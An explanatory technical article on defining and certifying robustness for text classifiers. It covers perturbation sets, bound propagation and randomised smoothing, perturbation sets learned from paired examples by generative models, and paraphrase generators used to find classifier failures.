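# Using paraphrase models and latent spaces to define robustness for text

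## Robustness certificates and why text lacks an agreed perturbation set

A machine learning model is robust if it keeps giving the same answer when its input changes in ways that shouldn't matter. Researchers have studied robustness most in image recognition, where an attacker can make a neural network mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Models that process text have the same weakness, and one that handles the usual wording of a request correctly may fail on another. Proving that a model never fails this way requires first defining the set of wordings that count, and nobody has a list or formula that does this for text. One response is to use a second model to define this set, either a paraphrase generator or a model that places sentences in a space of numerical codes.

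Most of the work concerns classifiers. A classifier is a function h that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list, usually the one it scores highest. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that the classifier gets it wrong, although a person would still give it the original label. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) describe a network trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. It classed a review containing "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but classed the same review as positive when "discovered" replaced "found".

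The perturbation set S(x) is the set of altered versions of x over which the model's answer must stay the same. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, describe it informally as the examples that count as equivalent to x. A threat model is a statement of what an attacker may do. It can also cover what the attacker knows (the usual assumption is everything, including the network's weights), but the part that matters here is the perturbation set the attacker may choose from. The attacker's problem is then

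maximise ℓ(h(x′), y) over all x′ in S(x),

where y is the correct label and ℓ is a loss, a number that grows as the model's output departs from y. The defender wants even the worst member of S(x) to get the right label. Both sides depend on S. If it is too small, success means little. If it contains a text whose correct label differs from that of x, the requirement itself is mistaken, and a model can only meet it by getting that text wrong.

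### Failed attacks and proofs

If an attack searches S(x) and finds no adversarial example, the model is empirically robust, which is a fairly weak property. As Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, it means only that this particular attack failed, and stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked sound. A certificate is a proof, or a statistical guarantee at a stated confidence, that the model's answer stays the same across all of S(x).

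*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, expresses robustness as a margin. For each wrong label, the margin is the smallest value over S(x) of the right label's score minus the wrong label's score. If the margin is positive for every wrong label, S(x) contains no adversarial example. The exact minimum is hard to compute, but a positive lower bound for each wrong label is enough to prove this.

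Accuracy under attack overestimates a model's true robust accuracy, while certified accuracy underestimates it. On film reviews, the best network that Jia and colleagues trained for provable robustness scored 75.0% under attack and 74.2% certified, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two close figures. The same architecture, trained instead by adding altered examples to its data, scored 35.2% and 0.3%. It is unclear how much of this gap comes from failures the attack missed and how much from correct answers the proof method was too crude to confirm.

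Bound propagation replaces each number in the network with a range. The simplest form, interval bound propagation, starts from a box that contains every member of S(x) and computes lower and upper limits for each neuron, layer by layer, from the limits of the neurons that feed it. For example, if a neuron computes 2a − b, with a and b each between 0 and 1, its output lies between −1 and 2. A ReLU, a common unit that passes positive numbers on and turns negative ones into 0, narrows that to between 0 and 2. At the last layer, the method checks whether the lowest possible score of the right label exceeds the highest possible score of every other label. This is fast. Jia and colleagues certified 1,000 reviews in 5 seconds, while their attack took over three hours on the same reviews. But interval arithmetic ignores how neurons depend on one another. If b always equalled a, the true range of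 2a − b would be 0 to 1, but the method would still give −1 to 2. The bounds get looser with depth, and *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) lists no interval result for BERT, a widely used language model, because they became too loose to use. Other versions, such as CROWN, bound each neuron by linear functions, which takes longer but gives tighter limits.

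Given enough time, a complete verifier always either proves the property or produces a counterexample. The usual method, branch and bound, starts with bounds that are quick to compute. If they are inconclusive, it picks a ReLU whose input might be positive or negative and splits the problem into those two cases. The unit is linear in each case, so the bounds tighten. Once a branch has no undecided units, linear programming solves that branch exactly. The number of branches can double with every split, and the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves all cases in time polynomial in the size of the network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports recent results. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines CROWN-style bounds with branch and bound. One benchmark uses image classifiers that its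 proposer trained specifically to be provable. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, one of these networks labelled 83.54% of unaltered images correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 66.04% of images against changes of up to 2/255 of the full range in every pixel value. For a network trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.19% and 35.49%. Across the benchmark's six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 problems remained undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

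Randomised smoothing does without any analysis of the network's inside. Given an arbitrary classifier f, Cohen and colleagues define a new classifier g: add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to x, and let g(x) be the label that f is most likely to return. Suppose f returns the top label with probability at least p₁ and any other label with probability at most p₂. Then g returns the same label for every input within Euclidean distance

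R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

of x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, R comes to about 0.64. The intuition is that a short move of the centre shifts the cloud of noisy inputs only a little, so a label with a large majority keeps it. Since nobody can compute the two probabilities exactly for a neural network, one estimates them from samples, and the certificate holds at a stated confidence such as 99.9%. It also applies to g and says nothing about f. In exchange, f can be as large as one likes. For text, where Gaussian noise on words makes no sense, researchers randomise the words themselves. In the survey of text certificates by Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, the largest model with a deterministic proof has on the order of a million parameters, while smoothing reaches about a billion.

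### Why pixels have a ball and sentences do not

All of these methods take S(x) as given. For images, S(x) is usually a ball, the set of all x + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. If the norm is the largest change to any single value and ε is 8/255, each colour value on the usual 0 to 255 scale may change by up to 8. For small ε, every image in the ball still shows what the original showed, and Casadio and colleagues observe that every point in the space corresponds to a valid image. Anyone can check whether an image is in the ball by subtracting the original and measuring the difference. But the ball leaves out many changes that people see past, such as Wong and Kolter's examples of changes in weather and graffiti on traffic signs, and general invariances of this kind can be virtually impossible to write as equations.

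Casadio and colleagues study chatbots that the law may require to disclose that they are machines, so a classifier has to recognise when a user is asking. One way to ask is "i really like too [sic] chat to a human. are you one?" Users could also ask "Am I speaking with a person?", "Am i texting to a real human?" or "Aren't you a chatbot?" These call for the same disclosure, though they share few words with the first question and the last reverses the yes-or-no answer. Vicuna, a large language model, rephrased the first question as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which still mentions enjoying conversation but no longer asks whether the other party is human.

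Counting changed words does not give a set that includes three of these rewordings and excludes Vicuna's. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies predictions against any change of up to d tokens (words or pieces of words), comparing the two texts position by position. This set is clearly defined, but it doesn't help with the disclosure questions, which differ from the original in length and word order. It can also include changes that alter the meaning. In "Is it safe to take these painkillers with a glass of wine?", another query from Casadio and colleagues, replacing "wine" with "water" changes only one word, but a classifier that flags dangerous combinations should change its answer.

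Perturbation sets for text very often have two kinds of error. A missing paraphrase is a rewording that keeps the original's meaning but is left out of the set. A spurious member is a text in the set whose meaning differs from the original's. For a small pixel ball, only the first kind is a serious worry. For sentences, enlarging the set to include more paraphrases tends to add spurious members as well.

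Another complication is that a text's label may stay the same when its meaning changes. Calling a film's monster "dorky" is not quite the same as calling it "cheesy", but both are unfavorable, so the sentiment label doesn't change. In other tasks, much smaller changes matter. Casadio and colleagues note that replacing "good" with "best" can alter whether one sentence follows from another. A set of texts that only share a label therefore has to be redefined for each task, whereas a set that truly share a meaning would work for any task.

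### Synonym substitution

The best-established formal definition for text allows only synonym substitutions. Jia and colleagues give each word a short list of permitted substitutes, and S(x) is every sentence that can be made by keeping each word or replacing it with one of its substitutes. Each list contains up to eight of the word's nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) that earlier researchers had adjusted so that antonyms lie far apart. At test time, they also discard substitutions that a language model scores as much less likely than the original wording.

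The median review in their data has 10³¹ variants and the largest has 10²⁷¹, far too many to check one at a time. Interval bounds make this unnecessary. For each position, the method draws the smallest box that contains the vectors of all permitted words, then propagates the boxes through the network as above. Each box also contains many points that are no word's vector, which can make the proof harder but not invalid. Jia and colleagues also train the network to keep the upper bound on its loss small. This training produced the 74.2% certified accuracy but lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

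Earlier attacks applied substitutions one after another, looking up neighbours of neighbours, so the text could drift away from its starting point. Jia and colleagues instead define every substitution relative to the original word and forbid repeated substitutions. They also tried treating all words linked by a chain of substitutions as one word, but words far apart on a chain can differ in meaning even when each step looks harmless. Of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, 19,122 fell into a single class, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

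A synonym set contains no insertions, deletions or changes of word order, so every one of the disclosure questions above is a paraphrase it misses. The rule for combining words is hand-written, but the synonym lists come from trained word vectors and a trained language model. Learned components therefore already have a small influence on what counts as the same text, limited to individual words and to lists a person can inspect.

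Seven years later, synonym sets are still in use. In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) again let the attacker replace each word with one of its nearest neighbours in a vector space, and they certify two older kinds of network, recurrent and convolutional. Their method limits how fast the output can change with the input and how fast that rate can itself change. They report 90.7% certified accuracy on a dataset from Yahoo. They stay with word substitutions because attacks that paraphrase whole sentences often alter the meaning. They also object, reasonably, that many certified defences assume the defender knows the attacker's synonym list. Their own bound applies to any shift of the input vectors, so training needs no such list, but certifying a particular prediction still requires specifying which words the attacker may use.

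### Generative models and the uses researchers make of them

To go beyond single words, researchers use models that produce or encode whole texts. An encoder is a network that turns an input into a list of numbers, called its code. A decoder turns a code back into an output, and the latent space is the space of all codes it can decode. Researchers hope that nearby codes give similar outputs, which would make distance meaningful again.

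A variational autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder trained together. The encoder returns a probability distribution over codes rather than a single code, and training keeps that distribution close to a simple reference distribution, so that codes drawn from the reference also decode into plausible outputs. A generative adversarial network trains a generator, which makes outputs from random codes, against a discriminator, which scores them as real or fake.

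Most text decoders are autoregressive, meaning they produce one token at a time, each depending on the tokens before it. Changing one token therefore alters the probabilities of all later ones. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) treats this as a basic obstacle to certifying generated text, since a guarantee for a single token assumes that everything before it stays fixed.

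Such models can define a learned perturbation set, in which a trained model's outputs replace a written rule. The model that decides which texts belong to the set is the specification model. Researchers disagree about how much to rely on it. Wong and Kolter, working with images, accept the learned set as the threat model and certify classifiers over it. A more cautious approach uses paraphrase generators only to search for failures. Each failure is evidence if the paraphrase kept its meaning, but finding none does not prove robustness. Casadio and colleagues work without a decoder. They draw a region around the vectors of a sentence and its paraphrases and verify that a classifier gives the same answer throughout. Others train on generated text and measure whether the model improves, but offer no proof. There is also a more basic doubt about whether a learned model can serve as a specification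 at all. If Vicuna defines the set, for example, its rephrasing means that a classifier can be certified only if it treats a question about enjoying conversation as a question about being human.

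## Learning the perturbation set from examples

Vicuna is a general-purpose model, and nobody fitted it to the kind of rewording that matters for disclosure questions, but a specification model can be fitted more closely. Wong and Kolter observe that examples of a change may be easy to collect even when no formula describes it. For instance, a dataset can contain clear and foggy versions of the same photograph. Their method trains a generator on pairs (x, x̃), where x̃ is an altered version of x that should count as equivalent, and assumes nothing about the kind of alteration. The generator then produces similar alterations of new inputs.

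One reason to learn the perturbation set from examples is that pixel balls and synonym lists leave out so many of the changes people care about. A learned set only approximates those changes, but we can measure how well it does so on pairs held out from training. It also works with existing tools, because attacks, adversarial training (training on the worst examples an attack finds) and randomised smoothing all work on a ball of vectors, which the generator's latent space provides.

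### The definition and two tests of quality

Let g be a generator that takes a code z of k numbers together with an input x, and returns an altered version of x. The learned perturbation set is

S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}.

The perturbation set consists of everything the generator produces from x and the codes in a latent ball of radius ε. Because the generator also receives x, the code only has to describe the change. Wong and Kolter attribute the sharpness of their images to this, since variational autoencoders that have to produce a whole image from a code tend to blur it.

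The set can also be defined probabilistically, with z drawn from a distribution p_ε that puts all its weight on the latent ball, and g(z, x) giving the parameters θ of a distribution p_θ over altered inputs. This version suits data augmentation, which adds random members of the set to the training data, so typical members matter more than the worst one.

Wong and Kolter propose two properties for judging a learned perturbation set, each defined for a single pair (x, x̃). The necessary subset property holds at error δ if some member x′ of S(x) lies within distance δ of x̃, for a distance such as mean squared error. A set that fails this test misses real alterations. The sufficient likelihood property holds at level δ if the density that p_θ gives to x̃, averaged over codes drawn from p_ε, is at least δ. Random samples from a set with this property should resemble real alterations.

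Both tests measure what the set leaves out. A set could pass the first and still contain any number of invalid perturbations. The second penalises these only indirectly, because giving them probability leaves less for x̃.

### The conditional variational autoencoder

To build the set, Wong and Kolter use a conditional variational autoencoder, a variational autoencoder in which every network also receives x. It has three parts. The encoder sees both x and x̃ and returns a Gaussian distribution over codes, q(z | x̃, x). The prior network sees only x and returns another Gaussian, p(z | x), with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x) for each coordinate. The decoder computes g(z, x), which serves as the mean of a Gaussian over images with variance 1 in every pixel value. Training raises a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the altered image:

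log p(x̃ | x) ≥ E[log p(x̃ | z, x)] − KL(q(z | x̃, x) ‖ p(z | x)),

where the expectation is over codes z from the encoder.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. For a Gaussian with unit variance, log p(x̃ | z, x) equals −½‖x̃ − g(z, x)‖² − (m/2) log 2π, where m is the number of pixel values, so maximizing it minimizes the squared error. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. It compares the encoder, which receives x̃ as input, with the prior network, which does not, and discourages the encoder from using codes that are very unlikely under the prior. After training, the latent ball consists of all vectors u with ‖u‖ ≤ ε, and each u corresponds to the code z = μ(x) + σ(x)·u.

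Theorem 1 in Wong and Kolter connects this objective to the necessary subset property. Suppose that for some pair the first term is at least R, and that coordinate i of the code contributes at most K_i/2 to the divergence. Choose a small α, and let r be the radius of the ball that holds a fraction 1 − α of a k-dimensional standard normal distribution. Then the latent ball of radius

ε = B·r + √(K₁ + … + K_k)

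contains a code whose output lies within squared distance

δ = −(2R + m log 2π)/(1 − α)

of x̃.

The proof starts from the fact that −(2R + m log 2π) is an upper limit on the squared error averaged over the encoder's cloud of codes. If this average is at most D, at least one code in the central 1 − α of the cloud has a squared error of at most D/(1 − α), because otherwise the codes in that region alone would push the average above D. This code lies within r of the encoder's centre, measured in the encoder's units. The latent ball, however, takes its centre and units from the prior network. The square root accounts for the distance between the two centres, and the constant B, which is at least 1 and depends on the K_i, accounts for the case where the encoder's cloud is wider than the prior's. Both corrections are small when the divergence is small.

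With two latent dimensions and α = 0.05, the share of a standard normal within radius r is 1 − exp(−r²/2), and setting this to 0.95 gives r = √(−2 ln 0.05), about 2.45. As the K_i go to 0, B goes to 1 and the square root term goes to 0, so ε goes to 2.45. If the reconstruction error also goes to 0, so does δ, and a disc of radius 2.45 contains a code that reproduces x̃ exactly. ε grows quickly as the K_i increase. With K₁ = K₂ = 0.5, B is about 1.54 and ε is about 4.8.

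The divergence and the decoder's error can both be zero only if every original has exactly one altered version, because at zero divergence the code carries no information about which alteration took place. If the same photograph can be foggy or blurred, the code has to distinguish the two, which makes the divergence greater than zero. Wong and Kolter note that practical autoencoders may be unable to reach these limits in any case.

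Theorem 2 gives a far weaker bound for the average member. The expected squared error of a random draw from the ball is at most δ times a constant H, which grows exponentially with the K_i and with r. Wong and Kolter consider the weaker bound partly desirable, because a set whose typical members were all close to one particular x̃ would have little variety.

No third theorem limits how far the worst member of the set can deviate. In an appendix, Wong and Kolter show why with a function that has a spike of height a and a base only 2/a² wide. As a grows, the function's average under a standard normal falls to 0 while its maximum goes to infinity. A decoder could likewise return nonsense for a few codes and hardly affect the training objective. They also argue against forbidding large deviations, because a rotated digit belongs in the set even though its pixels differ greatly from those of the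 upright one. This is reasonable for images, but it means that the theory covers only missing members, and the only way to check for spurious ones is to look at samples.

### Results on images

Wong and Kolter first learned perturbation sets whose true form was known. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they rotated, rescaled and shifted each digit at random. The member of the learned set nearest to the altered digit had an average error of 0.11, compared with 0.54 for a random member. Training on just one altered version of each digit gave a nearest-member error of 0.10, so the model evidently combined information across digits. Unstructured pixel noise was harder to learn, with errors of 0.25 or more.

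The main experiment uses CIFAR-10 photographs with twelve kinds of corruption at the highest severity, such as fog, snow, motion blur and JPEG compression. Pairing each of 50,000 photographs with its twelve corrupted versions gives 600,000 pairs. The nearest member of the learned set had an error of 0.005, and a random member had an error of 0.029. Wong and Kolter set the radius to 28, the smallest that contains the encoder's mean code for every pair in a validation set. A quarter of the codes lie within 2.7 of the centre, half within 3.9 and three quarters within 10.2. The distance varies with the kind of corruption. A ball of radius 5 contains all the motion blur, defocus blur and JPEG compression but no fog, frost or snow.

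They then trained classifiers in several ways and attacked each with a gradient search through the latent ball. In the table, "corrupted" is accuracy on ordinary test images with the twelve corruptions, and "unseen" is accuracy on three corruptions absent from training. The last three columns show accuracy under attack at each radius. All figures are percentages.

| Training method | Corrupted | Unseen | 2.7 | 3.9 | 10.2 |
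|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 67.0 | 68.1 | 20.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| AugMix (generic augmentation) | 68.8 | 82.9 | 39.5 | 34.4 | 16.8 |
| Adversarial training, Euclidean pixel ball | 74.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 | 48.1 | 20.6 |
| Adversarial training, maximum-norm pixel ball | 71.2 | 80.3 | 60.2 | 50.7 | 23.6 |
| Training on the corrupted images | 87.7 | 85.0 | 42.4 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| Random samples from the learned set | 90.5 | 89.6 | 68.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
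| Adversarial training on the learned set | 90.3 | 89.9 | 72.1 | 66.1 | 55.6 |

At radius 3.9, adversarial training on the learned set beats training on the corrupted images by 66.1% to 37.2%. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 17.8%, which belongs to radius 10.2 and makes the gain look larger than it was.) The attack columns are somewhat weaker evidence, because the learned set defines both the training and the test, so a classifier trained on it should do well. Wong and Kolter make the same point about the methods trained for other threat models. The first two columns are more convincing, because they test on real corruptions that the generator did not make. There, training on random samples from the set beats training on the corrupted images by about 3 points on familiar corruptions and by more than 4 on unseen ones.

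The second large experiment, on lighting, uses a public dataset of about a thousand real scenes, each shown under 25 lighting conditions. The task is to label every pixel with its material, such as fabric or plastic.

Adversarial training on the learned set reached 35.4% at the largest radius, 17, against 27.1% for training directly on the differently lit photographs. This time, however, the adversarially trained model did worse on ordinary test photographs, scoring 41.7% against 45.2%. At radius 17, dark shadows also began to cover the objects in the worst-case images, so some of these images may be spurious members of the set, in which the material is no longer visible.

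### Smoothing the latent code

The learned set also allows robustness certificates. Randomised smoothing works for any classifier of vectors, including the function that decodes a code z to g(z, x) and classifies the result. Wong and Kolter therefore add Gaussian noise to the code instead of the pixels, count the predicted labels, and apply the formula of Cohen and colleagues unchanged. The resulting radius is a distance in latent space and holds for the smoothed classifier. Smoothing doesn't require analysing the decoder, whereas a deterministic proof would have to propagate bounds through it.

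They drew 10,000 samples per image and allowed a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. Even if all 10,000 samples agree, the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.2 times the noise level σ, so they picked noise levels of 0.84, 1.22 and 3.19 to make 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2 just reachable. With σ = 1.22, they certified 66.1% of test images at radius 2.7 and 15.3% at 3.9. With σ = 3.19, they certified 39.4% at 3.9 and none at 10.2. (For this last model they also list 86.7% at radius 2.7. That equals its accuracy on clean images and exceeds its 84.7% on corrupted ones, so it may be a slip.)

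The failure at 10.2 plausibly occurs because a typical sample at the largest noise level has a norm of about 23, close to the edge of the latent ball at 28, where the decoder was trained on few codes. Still, half of the test corruptions have codes within 3.9, including most of the defocus blur and JPEG compression. On the lighting task, 12.4% of pixels were certified at radius 7.35, which covers half of the lighting changes. How useful such a guarantee is depends on how well the generator matches real corruptions and lighting changes.

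### Methods that need no pairs

Paired examples are hard to collect, and two other groups learned perturbations without them. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, Hassani and Pappas, 2020) requires only two collections of images, such as traffic signs in sunshine and traffic signs in snow, and no sign has to appear in both. Its generator G(x, δ) takes an image x and a nuisance code δ from a cube of two to eight dimensions. Training makes the generator's outputs, as a set, resemble the snowy collection.

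Taken literally, that objective would be satisfied by a generator that discards x and returns some other snowy sign.

The architecture, an image translation system called MUNIT, prevents this by splitting each image into semantic content and nuisance content and varying only the nuisance content. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a learned model will reflect natural conditions.

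In one test, they trained a generator on images of traffic signs with no snow and with light snow, then used it to train a classifier on labelled snow-free signs. In the heaviest snow, this classifier scored 70.7%, while an ordinary classifier that had seen labelled examples of light snow scored 60.9%. In another test, they trained generators on ten classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and used them to train classifiers for fifty other classes. Accuracy rose from 26.9% to 53.0% on images with altered brightness and from 20.9% to 31.1% on snow, though AugMix did better on fog. They also compared copies of one generator saved at different stages of its training. The earliest copy produced noise and gave the classifier almost no benefit, while later copies helped more. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the approach, again with digits and traffic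 signs as test cases.

*Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2019) uses StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network for images whose code has separate parts for coarse and fine features. The paper assumes that the coarse part z∥ may affect the label and that the fine part z⊥, which mostly controls colour, does not. The perturbation set of an image x = dec(z∥, z⊥), where dec is the decoder, consists of all dec(z∥, z⊥′) with z⊥′ from the permitted fine codes. For a real photograph, the method first searches for a code that approximately reproduces it.

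On celebrity portraits, training against the worst fine codes raised accuracy at detecting smiles from 90.22% to 92.29%, while training on random fine codes raised it only to 90.36%. The worst-case search helped more when the generator had been trained on skewed data. In one test with coloured digits, 99.9% of the generator's training digits were red. A simple classifier scored 53.56% when trained on random samples and 85.00% when trained on the worst case.

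Gowal and colleagues concede that one can rarely find a suitable split of the code, because people often don't know which variations should affect the label. Wong and Kolter object that it isn't obvious what the resulting set will capture. Robey and colleagues say, in effect, that the paired approach handles simple corruptions while theirs handles harder natural ones. Both complaints have some merit, but only the paired approach allows the necessary subset test, which checks whether S(x) contains something close to a real x̃ that belongs to x. Without pairs, one has to judge the set by its samples or by the classifier's accuracy.

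### What changes when the input is a sentence

This construction relies on the data being images in its use of squared error, its Gaussian likelihood, and its assumption that a point between two good codes is also good.

An image within a small squared distance of x̃ looks like x̃, but sentences have no such distance. If a decoder writes "water" instead of "wine" in the painkiller question, it produces a different question even though almost every token is right. One could measure the distance between sentence vectors instead, but then a small δ means only that some encoder places the two sentences close together.

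The Gaussian likelihood is easier to replace. A text decoder gives each possible next token a probability, and the log-probability of a paraphrase is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Wong and Kolter do not consider this case, but the core of their first proof needs only a non-negative error with a bounded average, and the negative log-probability of a text can serve as that error. If the paraphrase's negative log-probability averages at most L over the encoder's codes, the latent ball of the same radius ε contains a code under which it is at most L/(1 − α).

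This guarantee is much weaker for text than for images. Suppose a paraphrase has 20 tokens and the model's average loss is 0.5 nats per token, so that L = 10. With α = 0.05, the theorem guarantees a code that gives the paraphrase a probability of at least 1 in 37,000, but the decoder may never produce it. If the decoder always picks the most probable next token, the theorem ensures that some code produces the paraphrase only when L/(1 − α) is below ln 2, because every token then has a probability above one half. L for the whole sentence would have to be below about 0.66. A decoder that samples its tokens gives almost every text some probability, so S(x) then needs a cut-off.

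The decoder's output can also stop depending on the latent code, a known failure of text autoencoders called posterior collapse. The learned perturbation set then shrinks to what the decoder would generate without the code.

The third assumption is that alterations between the observed examples are also valid. A ball contains every point between any two of its points, so S(x) includes all the intermediate alterations, even unobserved ones. This is often an advantage for photographs. Wong and Kolter show images that pass from fog through blur to coarse pixels, and each step looks like a possible bad photograph. It is much less clear what should lie halfway between "Am I speaking with a person?" and "Aren't you a chatbot?" Even for images, Gowal and colleagues avoid interpolating between fine codes because the result may not be a valid code. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial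 Attacks* (2026) does model paraphrases with continuous coordinates, but only in a small neighbourhood of one text, and it explicitly avoids claiming that paraphrases in general form a smooth surface.

### Paired data for text

For text, the pairs would be sentences and their rewordings. In the image experiments, the procedure ensured that the two images in a pair were equivalent, because a program added the blur or the lighting changed while the scene stayed the same. With sentences, someone has to judge whether each pair is equivalent. People can be paid to write paraphrases, but they will tend to write the kinds that come to mind. If a language model writes them, the learned set will include that model's mistakes. For example, a pair containing Vicuna's question about enjoying conversation would teach the generator that such a change is acceptable.

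Wong and Kolter set the radius of the latent ball to the maximum over the validation pairs, so a single false paraphrase with a distant code can enlarge the ball for every sentence. Bad pairs therefore do more damage here than in ordinary training data. Wong and Kolter would rather make the set too large than too small, to avoid understating what an attacker can do. That is the cautious choice for photographs, but for text a larger ball is likely to bring in more sentences that don't belong in the set.

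Two of their findings are more encouraging. First, one altered version per digit was enough, which suggests that text might not need many paraphrases of each sentence, provided that the same kinds of rewording recur across sentences. Second, the method doesn't strictly need an original. The lighting dataset has no neutral version of a scene, so they trained on random pairs of versions, and a group of paraphrases has the same structure. On CIFAR-10, always starting from the clean photograph gave a divergence of 69, while pairing corrupted versions with one another gave 183 and a slightly larger error. A set of paraphrases without a natural centre would probably also be harder to learn.

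### Whether anyone has built such a set

No one seems to have published a perturbation set for text that is defined as a latent ball, learned from paraphrase pairs, and then used as a threat model. Several methods do part of this.

*Latent Paraphrasing* (2024) probably comes closest to learning a perturbation set from examples. It places a small network inside a layer of a language model to rescale a sentence's internal features with some randomness. Training adjusts this network until the features at the layer's output have roughly the distribution that real paraphrases of the sentence produce. The network thus learns a perturbation from examples without decoding any paraphrase into words. But the method is meant to help language models absorb new facts without a fresh supply of paraphrases, and it sets no radius within which an answer must stay the same.

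*Same Question, Different Words* (2025) does use an adversary, which shifts a language model's hidden states as far as possible, subject to a limit on how much the shift may raise the model's prediction loss. The model is then trained to perform well despite the shift. The set of permitted shifts comes from that limit rather than from example pairs. The reasoning is that a paraphrase generally won't raise the loss by much. This may well be true, but a perturbation set needs the converse, and a shift that leaves the loss low could still correspond to a different question.

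*MPAT* (2024) parses a sentence into nested phrases and runs a paraphrase model on the whole sentence and on each phrase longer than one word. It uses the outputs directly as the altered texts for robust training, with no latent ball around them.

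## Paraphrase generators as attacks on classifiers

A paraphrase generator can also be useful for testing a classifier even if its outputs don't form the right perturbation set. A tester takes an input that the classifier gets right, generates paraphrases of it and looks for one that the classifier labels differently. The generator doesn't have to produce every real paraphrase, though the tester may miss some failures if it leaves some out. A person can discard any outputs that aren't real paraphrases when reviewing the cases found.

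### Back-translation

The simplest paraphrase generator is a pair of machine translation systems. One translates the sentence into another language and the other translates it back, which usually keeps the meaning but changes some of the words. An attacker who uses this method needs only the classifier's answers, not its weights. *TextFlint* (2021), a toolkit for robustness tests, includes back-translation as a check on whether a model has captured a text's meaning or only its literal features. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026), which tests models that turn texts into vectors, instead prompts a large language model to translate a text into a randomly chosen language, such as Turkish or Arabic, and then back.

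Trivial changes can break a classifier. *destroR* (2025) attacks classifiers of Bangla text. In one example, back-translation transliterated a word (respelled it by its sound) instead of translating it, and that alone changed the label.

Back-translated sentences tend to stay close to the original's syntax. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) found that 28.7% of them had the same top-level grammatical structure as the original, and that those that fooled a classifier differed from the original mainly in single words. A classifier could therefore pass a test built from back-translations and still fail when a user reorders the clauses.

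### Paraphrases with a chosen syntax

Iyyer and colleagues therefore built a generator that paraphrases a sentence to fit a target structure. They trained it on over 50 million sentence pairs from earlier work. Each pair consists of an English sentence s₁ from a Czech–English corpus and a machine translation s₂ of its Czech counterpart into English. A parser labels both sentences with a parse, a tree that groups words into phrases, so nobody has to annotate them by hand. The generator learns to produce s₂ from s₁ and the parse of s₂. Training also includes the reversed pairs, to offset the biases of the translation system.

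A full parse is an awkward way to specify a structure. The parse of "She drove home." is (S(NP(PRP))(VP(VBD)(NP(NN)))(.)), and the parse of a long sentence can run to hundreds of symbols. Iyyer and colleagues let the user give a template instead, which is only the top two levels of the tree. Here the template is S → NP VP, a sentence made of a noun phrase and a verb phrase. When they gave templates directly to the generator, it often lost the original meaning and wrote short, formulaic sentences. They solved this with two networks. The first writes a full parse from the template and the original sentence's parse, and the second uses that full parse to write the paraphrase. The first network's parses matched the template 99.9% of the time, but only 51.6% of the finished sentences did.

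Some templates don't suit some sentences. One turned "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" into "look at the time the thief comes". To remove such outputs, Iyyer and colleagues discarded paraphrases that shared too few word sequences with the original or whose sentence vectors were too far from the original's. The model that computed these vectors was trained on the same 50 million pairs as the generator, so it may have missed mistakes common in those pairs. After filtering, human raters still judged that 18.3% of sampled outputs were not paraphrases, about the same share as for plain back-translation.

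Iyyer and colleagues attacked two recurrent-network classifiers. One labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether one short sentence follows from another (entailment). For each sentence, they ran the controlled generator with ten templates drawn from the twenty most common. The baseline was the ten most probable back-translations. A sentence counts as broken if the classifier labelled the original correctly and at least one paraphrase incorrectly. To measure validity, three people labelled each of 100 adversarial examples per generator, and their labels were compared with the original sentence's label. In the last two columns, the classifier had also been trained on paraphrases from the same generator. All figures are percentages.

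| Task | Generator | Broken | Valid | Test accuracy | Broken after retraining | Test accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Controlled | 41.8 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 31.4 | 83.0 |
| Sentiment | Back-translation | 20.2 | 68.1 | 83.1 | 20.0 | 82.3 |
| Entailment | Controlled | 33.8 | 77.7 | 82.1 | 19.8 | 82.7 |
| Entailment | Back-translation | 20.4 | 81.0 | 82.1 | 11.2 | 82.0 |

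On sentiment classification, the controlled generator broke twice as many sentences as back-translation. For example, the classifier mislabeled "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" when the last five words were moved to the front. But the "broken" column overstates the classifier's failures, because people disagreed with the original label for about a fifth to a third of the adversarial examples. Multiplying the broken rate by the rate at which people agreed with the label roughly corrects for this. The corrected rates on sentiment are about 32% for the controlled generator and 14% for back-translation, so the controlled generator keeps its advantage.

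An adversarial paraphrase also counts as valid here as long as the label is unchanged. One paraphrase of a favourable review drops the words "moody" and "heartbreaking" and attributes the film's characters and script to an unidentified "he". A reader may well still call the result positive, but it isn't a paraphrase because it doesn't mean the same thing as the original.

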